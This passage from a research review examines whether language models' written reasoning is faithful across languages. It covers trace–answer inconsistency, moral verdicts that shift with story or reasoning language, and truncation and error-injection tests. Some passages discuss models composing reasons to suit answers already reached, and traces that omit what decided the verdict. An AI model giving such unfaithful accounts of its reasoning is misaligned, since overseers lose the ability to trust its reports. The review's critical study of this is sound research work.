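Script seems an unlikely explanation for this pattern. Ukrainian uses Cyrillic, but its results are much closer to those for Spanish than to those for Korean. When the models answered correctly, only Korean had an unusually high rate of inconsistent traces. Most of that excess came from a single subject, world history, where 44% to 51% of the Korean traces for correct answers were inconsistent, compared with less than 2% in English, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. A jump that large in one subject looks more like a fault in the data, such as answer options that didn't match between the Korean and English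 versions.

The results for wrong answers are harder to dismiss. Even without Korean, inconsistent traces for wrong answers were about 1.8 times as common in the non-Latin languages, partly because the models gave more wrong answers in those languages and partly because a larger share of the traces for those answers were inconsistent. Some of these traces reached no clear answer. When Llama 3.3 was asked in Korean what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries, it wrote that it might choose 40% or 55% but needed more data, and the trace doesn't show why it settled on one option.

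Mistakes by the automatic reader, Llama-4-Scout, could also account for many of the inconsistencies. In 24 cases where the two people agreed, it chose the same option only 62.5% of the time. An error rate of more than a third is a serious problem when the rates being measured are mostly below 10%, though the 24 cases may have been harder than average.

Llama-4-Scout appears to have misjudged one of the traces that Ovalle and colleagues give as examples of faulty traces. The question was where population growth has been fastest. In the trace, translated from Ukrainian, the model rejects option A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and chooses D, which describes Africa's growth as steady. Llama-4-Scout classified the trace as supporting A. Translation may have caused further errors. The researchers checked the translations of only 30 traces, all Spanish, and found mistakes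 in two.

Ovalle and colleagues also had Llama-4-Scout label the errors in the traces, using categories they had developed by reading roughly 100 traces themselves. The most common errors were ambiguous facts (24%), unsupported claims (23%) and conclusions that didn't follow (18%). An unsupported claim doesn't necessarily make a trace inconsistent. A trace that says Africa has the fastest population growth without citing any figures still supports the answer that it does.

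If a reader correctly judges that a trace is inconsistent with the model's answer, something outside the written reasoning must have determined that answer, so the inconsistency is useful evidence about faithfulness. A consistent trace is much weaker evidence, because a model could easily write steps that lead to an answer it had already reached.

### Which traces go with correct answers

Sun and colleagues treat both traces in a pair equally, but several training methods reward a model when its reasoning in another language resembles its English reasoning. Ki and colleagues tested whether traces that resemble the English ones are better. They used two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and two small Qwen3 models, in ten languages, with problems from the corrected version of MGSM and from AIME.

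They measured 16 features of each question and trace. Some compare the trace with the English one, in meaning or in the sequence of step types, such as planning, calculating and checking. Others describe the trace alone, such as its number of steps or the share of steps that the final answer depends on. For each feature, they estimated how much more often the model was right when the feature was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

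Most features of the reasoning traces were related to accuracy in the same way in every language. Traces that resembled the English ones were more often correct, as were traces with more calculation. Traces that expressed confusion were generally less often correct, and the number of steps made almost no difference.

However, on the grade-school problems, checking earlier steps was associated with correct answers in English but with wrong ones in Swahili and Telugu. In one problem, Billy has eight customers: three buy one DVD each, two buy two each, and three buy nothing. In English, the model checked that the groups added up to eight, moved on, and correctly answered seven DVDs. In Swahili, it kept returning to points it had already settled and answered ten. Checking may not have caused the mistake, since a model may check more when it is struggling with Swahili.

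On AIME math problems, English traces whose steps followed logically from earlier ones were correct much more often than other traces, but in some languages such traces were correct less often. This reversal may come from the measurement, because the program that checked whether one step followed from another was trained on English sentences and may be unreliable in other languages.

Ki and colleagues then tested whether these features could be used to pick better answers. Each model wrote 32 traces for every problem, and the researchers chose one according to a single feature. These are average accuracies for the four models:

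| Rule for choosing the trace | MGSM | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62% | 32% |
| Closest in meaning to the English trace | 64% | 35% |
| Closest to the English trace in its sequence of step types | 62% | 36% |
| Largest share of steps that lead to the answer | 64% | 40% |

Choosing the trace closest in meaning to the English one raised the smallest model's accuracy on MGSM from 36.9% to 43.0%, but the other three models gained less than two percentage points each. Neither kind of resemblance to English produced a statistically significant gain on AIME. Choosing traces with few irrelevant steps helped all four models and doesn't require an English trace. Part of that gain may come from avoiding traces that never reached an answer, because the measure of irrelevant steps works backwards from a step that states an answer.

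Resemblance to English will also inevitably correlate with accuracy to some extent, because the models were usually more accurate in English and two traces that end with the same number are more alike for that reason alone. A Bengali trace can therefore score well because it reaches the same correct answer as the English one, even if the English method is no better. The Bengali solution to the egg problem, which starts with the price of a single egg, would score lower for using a different method, although that method is just as good.

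## Moral dilemmas: separating the language of the story from the language of the reasoning

In 2014, Costa and colleagues found that bilingual people made more utilitarian choices in a foreign language than in their native one, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater total benefit. Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, cite this effect as a reason to look for a similar one in language models.

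The parallel with people is loose, partly because a model has no native language, though it has seen more text in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues also describe the effect in people as a shift towards leniency, but someone who would sacrifice one stranger to save five is not necessarily less inclined to blame people in everyday disputes.

By 2024, several groups had found that models' moral judgments vary with the language of the prompt. Vida and colleagues tested models in ten languages with the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and found inconsistent preferences. Agarwal and colleagues found that models' ethical reasoning changed with the prompt language. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) summarises both studies and adds a third, in which four models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values also varied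 across eight languages.

Other studies measured accuracy on moral questions with an agreed answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* that GPT-4 got 96.5% of short English questions right and 86.7% of the Vietnamese translations. They also found that most differences between languages were not statistically significant, and took this as a sign of inconsistency. That is backwards, because a difference that could easily be chance is no evidence that a model behaves differently between languages.

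Barua and colleagues separated understanding from reasoning on maths problems, but these studies could not because they changed the language of the whole prompt.

### Four combinations of story and reasoning

Li and colleagues varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. In one of their dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been together for six months. A model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and sided with them when it reasoned in Chinese, whether the story was in English or Chinese.

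To see whether this was typical, they gave nine reasoning models 847 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. They translated each set into the other language. For every story, the model had to say whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The share of stories in which it said yes is its blame rate. These are the rates for Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on the Reddit posts:

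| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Li and colleagues measured the effect of each language by changing it while keeping the other fixed. If Y(s, r) is the blame rate with story language s and reasoning language r, then

story effect = ½ × (|Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)|)

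reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)|)

For Ernie, the story effect is ½ × (2.5 + 2.8), or about 2.7 percentage points, and the reasoning effect is ½ × (21.2 + 26.5), or about 23.9 points. Ernie is an extreme case; for Claude Sonnet 4, both effects were below 3 points.

Li and colleagues report that, averaged over the nine models, the reasoning effect was 7.16 points on the Reddit posts and the story effect was 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the effects were 6.88 and 3.34. In both sets, the reasoning language changed the blame rate about twice as much as the story language did.

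The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. The blame rates that Li and colleagues list for each model give average effects of about 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the story language on the Reddit posts, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas. Some of the listed rates also look wrong. Grok 4's blame rate on English posts rises by 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, but another of their tables shows that only 12% of its verdicts changed. A blame rate can't change by more points than the percentage of verdicts that changed. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations, so it probably does matter more than the story language.

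### Average severity and individual verdicts

A different picture emerges from the flip rate, the share of individual verdicts that change. The flip rates below are averages of the figures for the nine models:

| | Changing the story language | Changing the reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in blame rate, Reddit posts | 3.46 points | 7.16 points |
| Shift in blame rate, Chinese dilemmas | 3.34 points | 6.88 points |
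| Verdicts that flipped, Reddit posts | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Verdicts that flipped, Chinese dilemmas | 16.1% | 13.1% |

On the Reddit posts, changing the language of the story flipped about as many verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language flipped more verdicts in seven of the nine models.

The two measures differ because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the blame rate. Suppose a model judges 100 stories and changes its verdict on 18. If 13 narrators go from guilty to innocent and 5 go the other way, the blame rate falls by 8 points. If the split is 10 and 8, it falls by only 2, even though 18 verdicts still changed.

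Models were fairly consistently more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese than in English. Li and colleagues matched 13,017 pairs of replies to the Reddit posts, so that the replies in each pair differed only in the language the model had to reason in. The verdict changed in 19.3% of pairs, and in about two thirds of those, the model blamed the narrator in English but not in Chinese. The net shift towards leniency in Chinese was 6.9 percentage points. By contrast, writing the story in Chinese made some models harsher and others more lenient.

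The claim that the reasoning language matters twice as much as the story's language is therefore true of average severity, which would concern a company that wants its model to be equally strict in both languages. But when someone asks about a single quarrel, the story's language is about as likely to change the verdict as the reasoning language is.

Changing both languages flipped 22.3% of verdicts on the Reddit posts, only slightly more than changing one. If the two changes had acted independently, the figure would have been about 30%, even after accounting for verdicts that flipped twice and so ended up unchanged. The same borderline stories probably respond to both changes. This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding in English that edits tended to change a model's verdict on the same stories where its verdict varied between identical runs.

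It is also unclear how many of these flips are due to language. Li and colleagues ran each combination once, at a temperature of 0. Even at that setting, a trivial change to the prompt can flip a borderline verdict, and they did not measure how often this happens within English. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figure of 7.5% for small edits is only a rough guide, because their models chose between five verdicts instead of two. With two options, trivial edits would probably flip fewer verdicts, so language most likely accounts for a good part of the 18%.

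### What the instruction changed besides the reasoning language

To control the reasoning language, Li and colleagues told each model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thought only in that language. They also told it to write all its output in that language. These instructions therefore changed the reasoning language, the reporting language and the character the model was supposed to play at the same time.

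When told to reason in Chinese about English stories, the models nearly always did, but some did not always reason in English about Chinese stories when told to. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 used English roughly three quarters of the time. Ernie used it for 37% of the Reddit posts and for none of the Chinese dilemmas.

Ernie's results are hard to explain by reasoning language alone. On the Chinese-language versions of the Chinese dilemmas, it blamed the narrator 43.6% of the time when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If its traces really were never in English, the language of the trace cannot have caused that 12-point difference. Being told that it was a native English speaker, or having to give its explanation in English, may have been enough to cause it.

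The three models that often failed to comply contributed much of the overall result. Their average reasoning effect was 10.7 points, compared with 5.2 for the six that complied more than 90% of the time. Among those six, the story effect was 3.5 points, so the reasoning effect was about one and a half times as large, rather than twice. The six-model result is the better estimate of the reasoning language's effect, though it still includes any effect of the persona.

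Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of persona from that of language in an experiment with 30 stories and three models. They compared each model's verdicts under a standard English prompt with its verdicts under two Chinese prompts, the usual one and one with an instruction to keep the moral standards it would apply in English. The instruction reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the English ones from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. They interpret Qwen's small reduction as a sign of an effect of language itself, and the larger reductions as a sign of a mixture of language and persona. But these reductions amount to about four verdicts for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, which is too few to tell the models apart.

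Trace length is another possible cause. The Chinese traces had about a quarter as many characters as the English ones, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. The models may have reasoned less in Chinese, but much of the difference in length may come from the writing system, because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a letter. "Paternity test" takes 14 characters in English, counting the space, and four in Chinese. The Chinese traces could therefore contain nearly as many steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare traces of matched length to find out whether length is a cause.

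Translation is a less serious problem for the reasoning effect than for the story effect. When only the reasoning language changes, the model reads the same story, and half of the Reddit comparisons use the original English posts. Measuring the story effect, however, means comparing a story with its translation. The language model that translated the Reddit posts also adapted them, changing YouTube clips to videos on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message to a link sent on WeChat. A model might judge the Chinese version differently because the story seems to take place in China.

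Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight of the models, translating the stories with Google Translate instead of a chatbot instructed to adapt the text. The story effect was 3.35 points and the reasoning effect was 7.79, both close to the original averages. The chatbot's translation choices therefore don't seem to explain the pattern, though Google Translate can also change the tone of a story.

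### Whether the models' moral priorities change

Li and colleagues conclude that when a model becomes more lenient in Chinese, this is mostly because it requires a stronger case before it blames anyone. A change in how the model weighs values, such as giving more weight to loyalty and less to equality, could also make it more lenient, but they attribute less of the shift to this.

Their analysis starts with the stories. Five language models scored how far the narrator of each story was guided by care for others, equality, proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. The scores run from −2, when the narrator acts against the value, to +2, when it is the narrator's main principle. Li and colleagues divided authority into family and institutional authority, which makes seven values. They then estimated how each score changes the odds of blame:

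log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Here p is the probability that the model blames the narrator, the x's are the story's scores, and each b is the weight on one value. The baseline b₀ is the model's severity when every score is zero.

On the English Reddit posts, Ernie's baseline was 0.218 (a 55% chance of blame) when it had to reason in English and −0.729 (33%) when it had to reason in Chinese. Its coefficient for care was almost the same in both cases, at −0.759 and −0.753. If the narrator scores +1 for care and 0 for everything else, the chance of blame falls to 37% with English reasoning and 19% with Chinese, and that gap comes almost entirely from the different baselines.

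Li and colleagues ranked the seven coefficients in each language condition and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give about 0.89, so the order changed a little. They describe the result as a drift in severity without a change in values.

This result is not direct evidence about the reasons the models gave, because the calculation uses only the stories and the verdicts. A model that wrote the same sentence in support of every verdict could still have seven perfectly stable coefficients.

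The examples that Li and colleagues print suggest the opposite. In one Reddit post, the narrator's sister and brother-in-law have moved in after losing their apartment to their child's medical debts. The narrator asks them to stop showering together because it makes the narrator's husband uncomfortable. When the story and reasoning were in English, the model blamed the narrator for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. When both were in Chinese, it defended the narrator on the grounds that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture, although nothing in the post suggests that the family is Chinese.

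In another dilemma, a moderator deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. The English explanation calls this censorship, while the Chinese one says that the moderator wanted to keep order and that social media management in China emphasises a clean online environment.

Li and colleagues contradict themselves about what this means. In their discussion, they deny that models adopt a different moral framework in Chinese, but in their conclusion they say that reasoning language activates different frameworks, and they cite these examples as evidence. The examples are weak support for that conclusion. They compare English stories and reasoning with Chinese stories and reasoning, so they can't show whether the language of the story or the language of the reasoning made the difference. Li and colleagues also picked them because the verdict flipped and the values involved seemed to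 shift a great deal.

A model can have stable priorities on average and still give very different reasons in particular cases. Applying Chinese customs to a few dozen of the 847 stories would barely change seven coefficients. Alternatively, the model may become more lenient in Chinese for some other reason, and then mention whichever consideration supports the lenient verdict. The respect for homeowners' rules in the shower case would then be an example of the third hypothesis, a reason composed to suit the answer. The explanation does at least reveal the assumption about Chinese families, whereas the explanations in Wong's medical experiment never mentioned where the patient might be.

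### Moral verdicts in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) covered more languages but did not separate the language of the story from that of the reasoning. They tested 13 models with publicly available weights, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The questions came from English benchmarks and a Chinese one, with machine translations into the other languages.

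On the translated English questions, models' verdicts differed between English and Spanish 18% of the time, between English and Russian 20%, and between English and Chinese 21%. These rates are similar to the 22.3% that Li and colleagues found on Reddit posts when they changed the language of both the story and the reasoning, although the questions and most of the models were different.

To avoid the problems of translation, Farid and colleagues also used UniMoral, a set of dilemmas for which people in each language had chosen the better action. There were 194 per language. The score is a weighted F1, which combines how many of a model's answers of each kind are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds, and has a maximum of 1. These are averages over the 13 models:

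| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that models do best in English even when compared with native speakers' judgments. This seems right for most of the models, but the size of the gap probably has little to do with morality. Random guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5, but in Hindi, 11 of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less, and two of them scored 0.13. Scores that low suggest unreadable replies, or the same answer given to almost every dilemma. The Hindi dilemmas were not impossibly hard, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 in Hindi and 0.77 in English.

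It is also unclear whether the dilemmas were parallel across languages. Farid and colleagues say that UniMoral's scenarios were collected independently in each language. If so, the English ones may be easier. But they also compare verdicts across languages dilemma by dilemma, which only makes sense if the dilemmas correspond. In that comparison, verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed only 9% to 13% of the time. If the dilemmas do correspond, part of the gap between 0.75 in English and 0.57 in Russian may come from Russian speakers choosing differently, rather than from the models changing their verdicts.

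The results on the Chinese benchmark do not settle whether English has a general advantage. Average scores were about 0.52 in English, 0.51 in Russian and 0.46 in Chinese, all close to chance.

### Which ethical theories the explanations use

The verdicts differed between languages, but Farid and colleagues found the explanations more alike. They used Llama-3.3-70B to score how far each explanation from Qwen3.5-27B, their most accurate model, relied on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, with 38% to 56% of the total. Deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, was the most common in Hindi, with 38%.

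These results all come from one model's explanations, as classified by another model. One expert checked 40 explanations, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi, and none in the other four languages. The expert's scores differed from Llama's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. If the ten scores add up to 1, these differences don't necessarily show close agreement, because the average score is only 0.1 and a judge that gave every theory 0.1 could do nearly as well.

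Many of the prompts also named an ethical theory. The Hindi prompt for one set of questions told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics and should decide by the greatest overall well-being. Other prompts explained deontology or virtue ethics before asking for a verdict. A model that follows such instructions will mention the same theory in every language, even if it would have given different reasons without them. The similarity in reasoning between languages may therefore come partly from the prompts.

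Every language had the same question sets, so the choice of questions alone cannot explain the Hindi exception, but the model's difficulties with Hindi could. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.45 on the utilitarian questions in Hindi and 0.94 in English. If many of its Hindi replies to those questions were unusable, the remaining explanations would contain less utilitarian reasoning. Farid and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on duty is broadly consistent with South Asian moral norms, but they did not rule out this simpler explanation.

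They also tested whether moral words in a question predicted the verdict, using a dictionary that scores words for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In English, Chinese and Russian, words associated with care and fairness made models more likely to permit the action, while words associated with the other three values made them less likely to. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that priorities are similar in English and Chinese. The pattern differed in other languages. Loyalty words made models much more likely to permit the action in Hindi, and fairness words made them less likely to in Spanish. Priorities that are similar in one pair of languages may therefore differ in others, although a translated dictionary is a crude way to measure them.

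Finally, Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that also appeared in its answers. Only about 3% of its English text matched the training data word for word, so the model was not simply copying moral opinions. About 89% of the web pages that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those that matched its Spanish answers were in Spanish. They see this as evidence that the model draws on different sources in different languages and still arrives at similar moral ideas. But an exact match for a Chinese phrase will nearly always be in a Chinese text, so the search could not detect ideas that the model learned from English pages and later expressed in Chinese.

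### The same kind of reason with different steps

Farid and colleagues found that explanations are similar, but Sun and colleagues found that traces often differ in content. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies used different questions and also measured agreement at different levels. A label such as "utilitarian" covers any argument from consequences, while Sun and colleagues' S score measures whether individual steps match.

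In the shower dispute, one explanation might be that the ban adds to the strain on two exhausted parents, and another that it spares the household a daily embarrassment. Both are based on consequences, so both would count as utilitarian, even though they share no steps and support opposite verdicts. Farid and colleagues also labelled the stages of each explanation, such as identifying the problem or applying an ethical principle. Those labels are broader still, since almost any moral argument includes both.

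Farid and colleagues compare the totals for each language, which can also hide differences on individual dilemmas. Suppose half of a model's explanations are utilitarian in English and half are in Chinese. The totals would be identical whether the model gave utilitarian explanations for the same dilemmas in both languages or for one half in English and the other half in Chinese.

One of their own examples shows how much a shared label can conceal. The narrator has stopped exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking. The model had to say whether this was a reasonable explanation for stopping. It gave no readable answer in Hindi. In the other languages, it replied:

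| Language | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| English | Reasonable | The trainer's overwork is a fair and relevant factor. |
| Chinese | Reasonable | The need for rest and recovery is relevant. |
| Spanish | Reasonable | The reason is objective and external to the person. |
| Russian | Reasonable | Breaks caused by overload may mean the trainer is ineffective. |
| Arabic | Unreasonable | The trainer can no longer train people effectively, so continuing with her is pointless. |

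The English and Russian verdicts match, but the English reason excuses the trainer and the Russian one criticises her. The Russian and Arabic reasons both refer to her effectiveness, yet their verdicts are opposite. The Arabic reason seems to support the opposite verdict from the one it accompanies, because it is reasonable to stop if continuing is pointless.

### When the verdict changes but the reasons look alike

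Li and colleagues looked for such cases on a larger scale. They selected the quarter of the 13,017 pairs of replies to the same story in which the English and Chinese traces were most alike. The verdicts still differed in 14.5% of those pairs, compared with 19.3% of all pairs. When the short explanations given with the verdicts were also among the most similar, the rate fell to 2.9%.

The 2.9% is less informative than it looks. An explanation usually makes clear whether the narrator was wrong, so two explanations are bound to be less alike when the verdicts differ. Choosing pairs with similar explanations is therefore almost the same as choosing pairs with the same verdict. The 14.5% is better evidence, and suggests that many verdicts change without a large change in the trace. But Li and colleagues measured the similarity of whole texts, as Sun and colleagues' H does, and H often stays high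 when a step is missing or different. Some of these traces may contain a decisive difference that the measure missed.

If the steps differ, the changed verdict is not evidence that either trace is unfaithful. The English verdict may have depended on the guests' stress and the Chinese verdict on the homeowners' rights.

If the steps are the same, both texts leave out whatever decided the verdict, which could be chance or the severity that Li and colleagues measured. With English stories, Ernie seems to give a narrator's care for others the same weight under English and Chinese instructions, but it starts from a 55% chance of blame under the English instruction and 33% under the Chinese one. Two explanations could then cite the same facts and describe their importance correctly without mentioning the starting point, so the narrator would not learn that a different instruction could have changed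 the verdict.

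## Changing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Two almost identical traces can lead to opposite verdicts, so comparing traces cannot show whether the model used them. Researchers can test this more directly by altering a trace and asking for the answer again. Suppose a model refuses a loan after writing that the applicant's income is too low, and an experimenter changes "too low" to "high enough". If the model now grants the loan, the sentence made a difference. If it still refuses, the sentence probably didn't decide the answer.

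In 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited written reasoning (traces) in English to see whether the answers changed. Researchers have since tested other languages by cutting off part of the trace (truncation), inserting a mistake (error injection), or replacing the trace with one the model wrote in another language (swapping). These edits leave the question unchanged, unlike tests that delete words from it. They all measure dependence, meaning how closely the answer follows the trace.

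### Swapping traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues gave R1-Qwen-14B the 250 grade-school problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and used an opening phrase to make it reason in the language of each problem. They then paired each question with the trace for the same problem in another language and had the model give its final answer straight away. These are some of the accuracies:

| Language of the trace | English question | Chinese question | German question | Telugu question | Swahili question |
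|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| English | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Telugu | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Swahili | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

With Telugu traces, accuracy on the Chinese questions fell from 0.87 to 0.40. With Chinese traces, accuracy on the Telugu questions rose from 0.38 to 0.87, matching the original accuracy on the Chinese questions. The model could evidently answer Telugu questions when it had a good trace. This agrees with Barua and colleagues' finding that models lose far more accuracy by reasoning in Telugu than by reading it.

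It is less clear whether the model follows the steps of the trace it receives, because a finished trace usually contains the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger version of the same model on the same problems. When that model got a problem right, its finished trace nearly always contained the correct answer. A model given a Telugu question and a Chinese trace may therefore only have to copy the last number in the trace.

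The language of the question still mattered a little when the trace was identical. With Swahili traces, the model got 33% of the English questions right and 26% of the Swahili ones, a difference of about 17 problems. It may have understood the English questions well enough to correct some of the mistakes in the traces.

The low scores on German questions probably have a different cause. With English traces, the model scored 0.70 in German and 0.85 in Swahili, and it is unlikely to understand German less well than Swahili. The problem is more likely to be how it wrote its German answers or how the scoring program read them. Peter and colleagues found similar faults in earlier tests on MGSM.

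Zhao and colleagues also translated the traces into English before swapping them. They report that this usually helped when the original traces were in Swahili or Telugu, and conclude that the model makes better use of English text. Their figures show a benefit only for Swahili traces, where accuracy rose for nine of the 11 question languages and fell for none, with an average gain of less than two points. For Telugu traces, accuracy fell for ten of the 11, by about three points on average. If the model made better use of English text, accuracy should have risen in both cases, unless the translation program damaged the Telugu traces.

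They also used the measure of overlap between two sets of correct answers to compare the problems solved with the original and swapped traces. For Telugu questions, accuracy was 0.38 with the original Telugu traces and 0.87 with Chinese ones, so the overlap could not have been higher than 0.44. It was 0.41, which means that with Chinese traces the model still solved nearly all the problems it had solved with Telugu ones. A low score on this measure therefore doesn't show that the two sets of traces contain different reasoning.

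### Removing part of a trace or changing a number

Zhao and colleagues either divided each trace into thirds and removed one, or changed a number in the calculation in its last sentence. In the egg-farm problem, "147 × $2 = $294" might become "147 × $2 = $394". If the model then answers $394, it has copied the mistake.

The results for R1-Qwen-32B were very different in English:

| Language | Accuracy lost when the last third was removed | Accuracy lost when the number was changed | Wrong number copied |
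|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 points | 16 points | 12% |
| German | 30 points | 57 points | 43% |
| Chinese | 14 points | 64 points | 59% |
| Swahili | 20 points | 33 points | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. But the copying rates for their other models show that this is not a general rule:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
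|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 28% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 33% | 38% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

The two smaller R1 models copied the wrong number about as often in English as in many other languages. R1-Llama-70B copied it least often in Chinese. The Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language, except for Qwen3-32B in Telugu.

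### Why R1-Qwen-32B copied fewer mistakes in English

Removing the last third of an English trace caused a drop of 26 points, nearly as large as in German and larger than in Chinese. This is evidence against one explanation, that the English traces are less faithful because the model already has its answer and makes little use of what it has written. If that were so, the removal should have made little difference.

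In English, the model also did worse when the last third of the written reasoning was removed than when a number in it was altered. On at least a tenth of the English problems, it answered incorrectly without the last third but correctly with the altered number. It probably used something else in that part, such as the calculation that led to the number.

Liu and colleagues measured more precisely how early the model could give the right answer. They showed it none of its own trace, then the first 10%, the first 20% and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If a(r) is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of the trace, their summary score is the area under the curve:

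score = ∫₀¹ a(r) dr

A model that is always right from the start scores 1, and one that needs nearly the whole trace scores close to 0. R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.75 in English, 0.70 in Chinese and 0.67 in German. It could answer almost as early in Chinese and German as in English, yet it copied far more wrong numbers in Chinese and German. The correct number tended to appear earlier in the Chinese traces than in the English ones, so the English traces didn't contain the answer unusually early.

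Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the MGSM problems were first published in English and a model could have seen them with their answers during training. Liu and colleagues found that, without a reasoning trace, the model got about 20% of the problems right in English, French and Chinese. Memorised answers could therefore cover at most about a fifth of the English problems. The model also got a similar share right in Chinese, yet it still copied 59% of the wrong numbers there.

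Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had memorised answers, because they rarely gave a different one when the last number in the reasoning was wrong. But Qwen3-14B lost 40 to 75 points, depending on the language, when the last third of its reasoning was removed, which would not have happened if it had simply remembered the answers.

The third explanation is that R1-Qwen-32B is better at detecting errors in English. If it checks 147 × 2, it will reject $394. This would explain why it needed the end of the English trace but did not rely on the number there. It would also explain why, among the R1-Qwen models, copying fell more with size in English (from 56% to 26% to 12%) than in German (from 57% to 50% to 43%).

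This explanation seems the most likely of the three, though nobody has tested it directly. Running the same edits on newly written problems would at least rule out memorisation. If the explanation is right, the low copying rate doesn't indicate unfaithfulness, because a model that recalculates the last step from the earlier ones makes fuller use of its trace than one that copies the final number.

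Liu and colleagues' results do not establish that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already worked out internally, as they suggest. R1-Qwen-32B answered about 20% of questions correctly in English without a trace, but Zhao and colleagues report 96% for the same model with a complete one. A correct answer given before the trace is complete may also depend on the part already written. For example, if the model has written that the farm produces 147 dozen eggs a week at $2 a dozen, only one multiplication is left. Early correct answers were also rare on AIME competition problems, where the English score fell from 0.75 to 0.18. Part of that drop occurred because the problems were harder, since the model solved fewer of them even with the full trace.

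### How low accuracy hides dependence

A model can't lose many correct answers if it had few to begin with. R1-Qwen-7B solved only 5% of the problems in Swahili, or about 12 of the 250. Removing the last third of its traces lowered its accuracy by 3 points in Swahili and 43 in English. The English traces mattered far more by that measure, but the model lost about two thirds of its correct answers in Swahili and only half in English, so the Swahili traces mattered more relative to the number of correct answers.

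Neither comparison is reliable, because a dozen problems are too few and accuracy stays the same when an edit changes one wrong answer to another. The copying rate does count such changes. For R1-Qwen-7B, it was 53% in Swahili and 56% in English, so the model's answers depended on the last number about equally in both languages.

The same problem affects the area under the curve. R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.38 in Swahili, about half its English score, but it also solved only about half as many problems with the full trace. So the lower score doesn't show that the model needed more of the trace on the Swahili problems it could solve.

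Some of the Telugu results may be wrong. Removing the last third of R1-Qwen-32B's Telugu reasoning traces apparently raised its accuracy by 22 points. Zhao and colleagues report this as a 122% gain, which implies a starting accuracy of 18%, but elsewhere they list the model's Telugu accuracy as 45%.

### The Reliance Hypothesis

Resck and colleagues avoided the problem of low accuracy by measuring changes in the model's own answer, right or wrong. They propose that models rely more on their written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. If so, they should rely on it more in languages with less text, but only for questions that test knowledge. A model that can't recall a fact in Yoruba has to work from what it writes, whereas a calculation takes several steps in any language.

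Resck and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B on the same 1,347 exam questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The knowledge questions covered clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts. The reasoning questions covered formal logic and three kinds of mathematics. To estimate how much text the models had seen in each language, they counted word fragments in CulturaX, a large collection of web text with about 2.8 trillion fragments in English and 43,000 in Yoruba.

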